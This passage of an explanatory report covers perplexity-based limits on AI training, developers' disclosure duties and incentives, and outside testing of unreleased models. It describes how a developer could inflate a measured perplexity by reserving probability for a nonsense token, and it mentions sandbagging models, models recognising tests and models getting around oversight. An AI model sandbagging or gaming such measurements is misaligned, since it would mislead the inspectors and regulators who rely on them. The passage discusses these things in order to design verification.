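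Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress the score misses. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and calculated the log-perplexity of each one's base model (the model after pretraining), adjusted for differences in tokenisers. He then fitted a linear formula to predict a model's result on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, from its log-perplexity and release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in results.

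Among models with equal log-perplexity, later ones scored higher, by 6.9 index points a year. The best models with public weights improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so ability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as theirs (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Perplexity is therefore informative about ability, but roughly half of the progress came from something other than lower perplexity. The sample is small, at 19 models over 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

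### The choice of test text

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the growth of AI, raised two objections to OpenAI's chart, which shows little change for years and then a steep improvement. According to Mowshowitz, Ord suspects that this shape comes from how OpenAI measured the models. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent to AI's help with the research.

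Ord's other objection, as Ivanov reports it, is that the test text is code. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so they would get better at predicting it even if they had not improved at anything else. This is more plausible because *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that a model's benchmark scores depend strongly on how closely the words in its training text match those in the benchmark. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. He chose the code anyway because OpenAI relies most on that measure in its own work.

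Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using three datasets for each, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures correlated strongly, and his main result barely changed from one to another. But the correlation between individual datasets was sometimes weaker, and OpenAI's chart depends on only one dataset. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the *Paloma* benchmark from many kinds of text because they did not want to assume that perplexity on one kind carries over to the others.

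The test set is also small, which OpenAI admits, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose the losses on individual tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5. The average loss then has a standard error of 0.015 over 10,000 tokens and 0.0015 over a million. Comparisons between models are more precise, because all are tested on the same text and a hard passage raises every model's loss. But a small sample of one company's code may contain a few habits or repeated patterns that only some models have learned, and these can also affect the comparison.

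Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. They are right, since a model that predicts human writing well will also predict its errors. Pachocki, however, is arguing that better prediction brings new abilities, and a model can have those abilities while still making false statements.

### A scale with an unknown end

No model can reach a loss of zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The loss has two parts:

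loss = entropy of the text + the model's own error

The entropy is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, and nobody knows how large it is for OpenAI's code. The same drop in loss can therefore be a very different percentage reduction in the model's own error. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.69. If the entropy is 0.50, the model's own error falls from 0.26 to 0.19, a reduction of 27%. If the entropy is 0.65, it falls from 0.11 to 0.04, a reduction of 64%.

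Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in ability. A rival that sees its competitor's curve flatten could therefore mistake faster progress for a slowdown. The unknown floor also makes it hard to choose limits, because a gap of 0.05 between two thresholds might be a small step or most of the remaining distance.

### What Microsoft's score confirms

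Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, soon announced that the company's model MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft had used with OpenAI's permission. He put the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI, so the two companies' scores can be compared without conversion. Suleyman called this a special case, because other developers have different tokenisers and no access to OpenAI's code. He suggested they might need to report bits per byte and agree on other test sets.

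The result shows that a second company can run the test, and that OpenAI was not the only developer with a model scoring near 0.8. Microsoft has seen the test text and could tell whether it is a reasonable sample of code. But Microsoft measured only its own model. If OpenAI had reported 0.70 for a withheld model that really scored 0.76, MAI-2 Base would still have scored 0.819 and Microsoft would not have noticed. Outsiders also have to rely on Microsoft's own report of MAI-2 Base's score.

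Another problem with sharing the test set is that the company receiving it may train its next model on it, by accident or on purpose. That model would then score better than it should.

### The proposed limits

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to train models beyond it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would judge this by an agreed milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in a model's written reasoning. They would set further limits in the same way. He also wants developers to agree on how to test such models and challenge each other's safety arguments by the time anyone first uses the models. For a withheld model, that would mean before internal use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist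 calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not propose a level for the first limit or a date for it to take effect.

This is urgent because AI may soon speed up pretraining research. Pachocki thinks that a sudden run of results like the one in mathematics could happen in pretraining as early as 2027, and that progress in monitoring would probably not keep up. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and today's methods of checking their behaviour to work less well.

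OpenAI adopted the idea as a company position on 30 November. It calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. OpenAI also wants limits on how far AI surpasses human intelligence, even if developers give it the right goals, because people may be unable to control something they cannot understand. The company says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors apply similar standards, and that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

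Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on loss accounts for the ways developers keep finding to train better models with the same number of chips. An employee of METR who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, but had doubts about whether perplexity is exactly the right measure. Developers can also measure loss during training and stop before crossing the limit, while many dangerous abilities are discovered only in tests of the finished model.

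Even if everyone obeyed the cap, progress would continue through post-training. Ivanov estimates that the cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the trend among models with public weights holds for the leading companies. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and staff into methods the cap doesn't cover.

### What an inspector would need

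A limit also changes how a dishonest developer would cheat. A company that wants to impress investors or rivals benefits from a low score, which it can get by training on the test text, but a company near the limit wants a high score. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it may be as capable as any other model.

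One less obvious way to do this is to modify the model so that it always reserves 10% of its probability for a nonsense token that never appears in the test. The probability of every correct token then falls by a tenth, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. A model with a true score of 0.70 would score about 0.81. In everyday use, the developer could discard the nonsense token without hurting the model's performance. An inspector with the weights could spot this trick, and could deal with many others by briefly training the model on text similar to the test before measuring it, much as fine-tuning recovered the performance of the sandbagging models.

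To confirm a model's score, an inspector needs the probability that the model gave to every token of a chosen text. This requires either the weights or a connection to the model that returns those probabilities, so chatting with the model is not enough. The test text should be new to the developer and written after the model's training data ends, as Ivanov's was. OpenAI's snapshot meets neither condition for an outsider, who must trust the company that no part of it, and no near-copy, got into the training data.

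The inspector and the developer must also agree on the details of the measurement, including the length of the tokens in bytes and how much earlier text the model can see for each prediction, since more context usually makes the next token easier to guess. Two laboratories can check that they measure alike by testing the same public model. OpenAI's GPT-oss would suit this, because its weights are public and it uses the company's current tokeniser. If the two results differed, that would suggest the laboratories were using different methods.

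They would also need a rule about which snapshot to test. Pachocki's measure applies to the base model, but he notes that newer methods can blur the line between the phases of training. If a developer mixes reinforcement learning into pretraining, there may be no snapshot that corresponds to the base model in older systems, and the developer could choose whichever snapshot suits it.

The inspector has to know that the weights under test are the ones the developer uses. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm that a particular set of weights produced a score without revealing the weights, but they would not show whether the developer had a second model with a lower loss.

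## What developers must disclose and why they disclose or stay silent

Most of what outsiders know about a withheld model comes from its developer, through a system card, a blog post or a confidential report to a regulator. The law requires some of these disclosures, and the rest are voluntary. To interpret a voluntary statement, or the lack of one, a reader needs to know what the developer stood to gain by disclosing or staying silent.

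### What the law requires before release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the clauses that cover unreleased models. They require the framework to explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it handles the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use.

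The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. This duty applies even to models that no customer will ever use, though the public does not see the summaries. The company does not have to list its models or report their scores, so the regulator could still not know how many models it has.

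SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. By that definition, Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview when partners began using it to secure their own software, although it never released the model to the general public. The law doesn't require this report for a model that stays entirely inside the company.

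Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to address internal use in their public frameworks and to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks. The framework requirement is worded almost identically in both laws. A company that already writes the Californian reports will have little new to prepare.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the European market. A company that plans to do so must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the threshold for "systemic risk", normally 10^25 operations, so it may have to notify before training ends. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. According to Charnock and colleagues, the report must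 describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

The Act mostly does not cover a model that never reaches the European market, because it exempts research and development done before a model's release there. One of the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, also excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. It is unclear whether the recital would exclude a model that writes the training data for its developer's next commercial release.

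Congress may replace the state laws. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply much of California and New York's approach nationally, including reports on the risks of internal use. Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter post *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill would permanently override the states' rules and give enforcement to one official in the Department of Commerce, so nobody else could enforce the law if that official had no interest in doing so.

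### What a useful report would contain

Neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a developer should disclose about its internal models, so companies largely decide for themselves. In the 2025 AI Frontiers report, Acharya and Delaney argued that developers should be more open about their most capable internal systems while still protecting them from thieves and rivals. They cited an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but would not be available to the public for months. They wrote that policymakers were debating chatbots and deepfakes while the most capable systems were hidden from public view.

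Charnock and colleagues cite two other works that make a similar case. Stix and colleagues (2025) warned that an internal model could exploit its access to weights and training systems. Kwon and Casper (2026) observed that internal systems, unlike most products on sale, keep changing through further training, so a report tied to a launch would soon be out of date.

Building on this work, Charnock and colleagues listed questions for developers to answer. The questions apply to any model that a company uses for "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. This includes a public model that helps build its successor, but not a shelved model that nobody is running, even though someone could still steal its weights.

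The questions fall into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Under usage, for example, a developer would say how long its models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. The capability questions are the most relevant to what a withheld model can do:

- How are the internal models related to the public ones? They may belong to the same family, or be fine-tuned or distilled versions (a distilled model has learned to imitate a larger one).
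- How do they score on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro?
- What share of the computation that the company spends on running models internally goes to these models, on average over the past month?
- Broadly, how do their abilities differ from those of the public models, for instance through a leap in hacking skill?

The last of these is also one of four questions that Charnock and colleagues would ask first because the answers are useful and place little burden on the company. An honest answer to it would reveal an undeclared stronger model, like the one that scored 85% in the earlier example.

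Companies are asked about computation partly because a shift of computing power towards internal use may indicate that a company is automating its research. They will be reluctant to answer for the same reason. Charnock and colleagues admit that rivals could use the figures to infer a company's strategy, or to learn of a new training run long before the product appears. Rivals might respond by speeding up their own research. The benchmarks are expensive to run reliably, and the strongest models may soon score too close to the maximum for the results to mean much.

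Their main remedy is to publish summaries and give the details in confidence to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. A company could give regulators the family tree of its models immediately and publish it after a short delay. It would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer regular reports to a section in each system card, because a card might leave out internal work unrelated to the model being launched.

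Giving regulators a confidential version solves much of the problem with rivals, but a company with weak safeguards still has reason to hide them from regulators, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite METR's concern that a company under pressure to publish its findings may examine its own practices less closely. That would be a particular problem under SB 53, where the summaries can only be as informative as the assessments behind them.

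Charnock and colleagues think that developers have little incentive to mislead, because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use against a company whose claims turn out to be false. This argument is reasonable for a product, because thousands of customers may discover that a claim is false, but it is weaker for a model that nobody outside the company ever uses. Charnock and colleagues also concede that a report's contents may be difficult to verify.

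### When silence gives the worst away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that companies will disclose almost everything even if no law requires it. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers at no cost. Buyers know that the seller has this proof, so they assume the worst if the seller stays silent.

Suppose many developers each have one new model, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. Investors can't see a model's quality unless its developer discloses it, so they value every silent developer at the average quality of the silent group's models. If nobody discloses, that average is 50, and every developer with a model better than 50 gains by proving it. Once they do, the average for the rest is 25, so every developer above 25 discloses too. The average then falls to 12.5, and this continues until only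 the developer with the worst model has nothing to gain by disclosing.

Now suppose that disclosure costs 15, perhaps because rivals learn from it. Let t be the quality at which a developer gains equally from disclosure and silence. The silent developers are spread evenly between 0 and t, so investors value each of them at t/2. A developer of quality t that discloses ends up with t − 15. Therefore

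t − 15 = t/2, so t = 30.

Developers with quality above 30 disclose. Those below 30 stay silent, and investors value each of them at 15. When quality is spread evenly like this, the cut-off is twice the cost of disclosing, and nobody discloses once that cost reaches 50.

### Why the argument fails for withheld models

In the example, all developers want to look as good as possible to a single audience, but an AI developer has at least two audiences that want different things. Investors are pleased to hear that an unreleased model can break into almost any computer, while a regulator may respond by restricting the model.

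Suppose that half of developers care mainly about investors and want their models to look strong, while the other half fear regulators and want their models to look weak. Disclosure is free, but outsiders can't tell which kind a developer is, and they guess that a silent developer's model has a quality of 50. Developers that want to look strong then stay silent if their models are below 50, and those that want to look weak stay silent if their models are above 50. The two silent groups are equally large and average 25 and 75, so the guess of 50 is right on average and outsiders have no reason to change it. Half of all developers therefore stay silent, and outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer has a weak model or a dangerous one.

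Outsiders also may not know that there is anything to disclose. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985, and a version of his argument fits withheld models well. Suppose that there are 200 developers that all want to look strong, and disclosure is free. A hundred of them have not finished a new model, and investors value their prospects at 50 each. The other hundred have finished models with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. If those below a cut-off t stay silent, there are t of them, with an average quality of t/2. The cut-off is where a developer does equally well by disclosing its quality or by joining the silent group:

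t = (100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t)

The solution is about 41, so about 41 of the hundred developers with a finished model can stay silent and be indistinguishable from those that have none, even though disclosure would cost them nothing. Investors can't penalize a company for silence when it may have nothing to report.

The assumption that disclosure has a fixed cost is also unrealistic, because rivals learn more from a strong model's results than from a weak one's. When a developer announces that its model has solved an open problem, every other laboratory learns that the problem is within reach. If the cost rises steeply enough with model quality, the developers with the best models will be the ones that stay silent.

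Companies often disclose selectively. OpenAI's loss figures showed that an internal model was better than its predecessors without revealing any particular ability that might alarm a regulator or help a competitor.

Grossman and Milgrom also assume that the seller can prove its claims. Without proof, a developer with a mediocre model can make the same claims as one with an excellent model. Buyers who believe such claims may be misled, but if buyers dismiss all unproven claims, the developer with the excellent model may be unable to convince them. For a withheld model, much therefore depends on whether anyone outside the company can contradict the developer's claims.

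### What the Mythos Preview card was for

The press and Anthropic's partners already knew about Mythos Preview when the company published the model's system card, so Anthropic could not have pretended that it had nothing new. It had much less to gain from silence because outsiders would have drawn their own conclusions. California law also probably required some kind of report, so the card was not purely voluntary.

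But the card runs to more than 200 pages and describes in detail worrying behaviour in earlier versions of the model, and no law required either. It is good evidence that a developer will sometimes publish information that reflects badly on it, but weaker evidence that developers will do so for models that nobody has heard of.

Withholding the model also made it easier for Anthropic to describe how dangerous it was. By describing the model's hacking skill, Anthropic told investors and customers that it was ahead and explained to officials why most people could not have the model. Publishing the same description while putting the model on general sale would have encouraged regulators to intervene, but because Anthropic restricted access, the danger became a reason to trust the company.

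This arrangement gives companies a motive to exaggerate. A developer gains prestige from an alarming model, and if it never sells the model, no customer will be disappointed. The motive is stronger for a model that never leaves the company than for Mythos Preview, whose partners could have contradicted false claims about its hacking skill. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

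Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer who uses these models at work, accuses the companies of this. It lists warnings going back to 2019, when OpenAI described its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release in full, and notes that every warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. The author admits having no proof that the timing was deliberate. The timing is also weak evidence, because these companies launch products so often that almost any date is close to a launch.

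The same post has a better example, from Anthropic's stock market flotation. In the prospectus it filed in October, the company told investors it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month to improve security, and listed this among the risks to its business. On 30 November, after the shares had begun trading, its chief executive described a delay, apparently the same one, as a safety measure. Both descriptions can be true, but the prospectus gives outsiders better evidence that the delay happened, because a company that makes false statements to investors risks being sued.

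Withholding a model can also weaken a developer's competitive position. In October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, made while defending the company, but if he is right, Anthropic lost a substantial competitive advantage in exchange for whatever publicity it gained.

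### Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026

Amodei (2026) has since proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a law that would impose duties on developers well before a model's release. It would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and limits on the overall pace of frontier AI development.

Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security risks before training it or using it internally, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer reports to the state on the risks of internal use but doesn't need permission to proceed.

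Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model with significantly greater abilities for research aimed at making future models more capable. An agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report on the proposals. The fear is that a new model will speed up work on its successor, which will then speed up work on the next one, until people can no longer follow what is happening. Amodei doesn't think today's models can build their successors without human help, but he expects that models may be able to soon.

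Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research into greater capabilities. It can use the model for security, alignment and safety work as soon as it has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei says the 14-day period may grow.

The company has also moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company has put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. The pause leaves the company with more unreleased models, at least for a while, so what it discloses about them matters more.

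#### How much time a wait would gain

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea with a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model estimates how quickly AI could advance once it does its own research. In it, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with their best existing AI model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

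The figures come from a single forecasting model, and other forecasts would give different figures, but the reason for the short delay seems sound. If each new AI model is only a little better than the last, a company loses little by using the older one for two months.

Besides causing delay, the wait would give people time to study a model before it influenced its successor. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use took 24 hours, so even 14 days would be a large improvement if testers used the time well. The wait would protect less against theft, which could happen on the first day, or against misuse by staff, who could be using the model for safety work throughout.

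#### Who would check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the day it begins. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, since Amodei doesn't say that anyone will check it or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from other work even in good faith, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, and Anthropic has begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

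A law would also have to define "significantly greater" abilities, because a developer that improved its model in many small steps could otherwise argue that no single step was large enough to trigger the deadline.

Mowshowitz supports the five principles but doubts that they would bind an uncooperative company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he praises the risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google have published, which often include details that embarrass the companies. But he doesn't see how to write a reporting rule that companies couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. He takes this as evidence that a company will describe its safety work one way to comply with the law and follow a different policy in practice.

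#### Two versions of a law

Six weeks before the essay, Anthropic had taken a much weaker draft bill to lawmakers. It would have let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures, but there they determine what a company has to report. Requiring the risk to be imminent would make it hard to block a model merely because nobody understood it well enough.

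Tech Trenches adds that the draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. In the essay, Amodei says federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been what Anthropic thought Congress would accept. Soon after the leak, an Anthropic policy lead had said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

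Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill on the dangers of AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the White House may still resist a bill that passes, because President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. For now, Anthropic can change its promise of a 14-day wait whenever it likes.

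## Testing by outsiders before release

A claim about a withheld model is more credible if someone outside the company has also tested the model. Until recently, outside testers were usually specialist groups that got a nearly finished model shortly before launch. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which is separate from the paper on internal models described above.

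Outside testers can miss a model's dangerous ability (a false negative) or overestimate how dangerous the model is (a false positive). Better access can reduce both errors. Testers who can fine-tune the model are less likely to miss a hidden ability, and testers who have time to repeat a surprising result are less likely to raise a false alarm.

### What each kind of access adds

Black-box access, the minimum a developer can offer, lets testers send prompts and read the answers. This is enough to find obvious dangers. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the results depend heavily on their skill at eliciting the model's capabilities.

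A helpful-only version lets the tester find out what the model can do when it isn't refusing. The developer can also switch off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers.

Customers often see only a summary of a model's hidden reasoning, the text it generates before answering. A tester who can read all of that text has a better chance of telling whether the model misunderstood the task, refused it or deliberately performed badly.

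Fine-tuning can recover abilities that prompts do not reach, as the sandbagging experiments showed.

Some testers can see the probability that the model gives to each possible token, which makes certain measurements far more precise. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, asking it 100 times gives an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, while a tester who can see the probabilities can read the 30% off a single query. This works for short answers, but a long hacking task can succeed in so many ways that the tester still has to run it repeatedly.

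White-box access, the deepest kind, lets the tester inspect activations, the internal numbers that the probes in the sandbagging exercise relied on. The tester can also use gradients, which show how small changes to the model's numbers would change its output, and fine-tune the model towards any goal.

Documents help the tester decide where to look. If the developer removed most virology from the training data, for example, a poor score in virology is more likely to reflect a real gap in the model's knowledge. A developer that won't share its internal results can still answer yes-or-no questions about them. OpenAI once confirmed to METR in this way that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

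By talking with staff, testers can learn of problems they would not have thought to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

One kind of access can't simply make up for the lack of another. A tester who has the entire training set but can only send prompts will still struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. Even with every tool available, a tester who has only three days won't have time to use most of them.

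### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside testers "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
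|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, snapshots from training, a version without refusals, full written reasoning, classifiers on or off | The model's standing instructions and tools, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | Models with a significant jump in ability |
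| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, full access to classifiers | Full internal test reports and transcripts, contents of the training data, design of the scaffold | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

The levels reflect one reading of the Code, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that other readings are possible. They think developers could already provide AL2 without much risk. But Sonnet 4.5's testers had a week or less, which is shorter than even the 20 business days in AL1. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a model whose weights were secret.

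Besides causing delay, a longer test gives the developer more time to change the model. If the developer keeps training it during those 20 days, customers or staff may end up using a different version from the one the testers examined.

### What ten runs can establish

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack. In April 2026, it reported that the model had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May, it reported that a newer checkpoint of the model had done so in 6 of 10.

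Three successes in ten runs leave the model's success rate very uncertain. If the runs are independent and the model succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of exactly k successes in ten runs is

P(k) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. The exact 95% interval runs between two values of p. At the lower one, a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper one it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 3 of 10, those values are about 7% and 65%.

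For 6 of 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, chance alone would split those successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but these two results are weak evidence of it. Even 100 runs with 30 successes would give an interval of 21% to 40%.

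The difference between a 7% and a 65% success rate matters a great deal if the first failure alerts the defenders. It matters less if the attacker can retry without being noticed, because even a true rate of 7% per attempt gives about an even chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

If all ten runs had failed, AISI could have ruled out only success rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Counting the steps each run completed gives more detail, but the 32 steps are not independent trials, because a model that gets stuck early may never reach the later ones.

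### The American review

The American government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would also hand over new models for testing before public release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

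The White House had ordered the removal while it finished an executive order on AI, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article also reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI continued testing without publishing the results.

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. According to *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop classified benchmarks of hacking skill, and the NSA's director decides whether a model crosses the threshold for coverage.

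Some of this secrecy is justified, since an adversary with the benchmarks could work out which attacks the government can detect. But as Hickok points out, the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

The administration finished the detailed framework by the start of August and has kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot tell what Astra had to do to pass, or whether it was possible to pass.

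#### The dispute over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It complains that the executive branch, without any law authorising it, is influencing which companies can release models and which customers get them (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have also asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A White House spokesperson answered that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

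On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government had to provide an index describing the records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September that identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

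The government says releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and expose confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on those arguments. According to the dates in the index, officials were already clearing organisations to use unreleased models five weeks before they finished the framework, so the government has been helping to decide who gets such models as well as testing them.

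American officials may therefore know a lot about some withheld models, while the public can't tell whether a given model passed, failed or never went through a review. The 30-day period is also counted back from a release date, so as far as outsiders can tell, a developer that keeps a model for internal use has no reason to submit it.

### The request to keep models from British testers

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also holds the secret framework.

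Much of the other coverage repeats Politico's article, so the number of reports does not show how strong the evidence is. The most useful addition is a British official's confirmation of the story, reported in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply.

There is firmer evidence that AISI had lost some access. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it had not received Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said the model was available only to certain American organisations. A Greek account of Politico's article, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*,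 adds that Anthropic was working with the American government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. This is consistent with the White House's request being the reason AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, but does not prove it.

The senior official told Politico that the policy had been for American officials to review every new frontier model first. Yet AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Both can be true if American officials had already finished reviewing Astra, in which case the policy delays British tests but does not prevent them.

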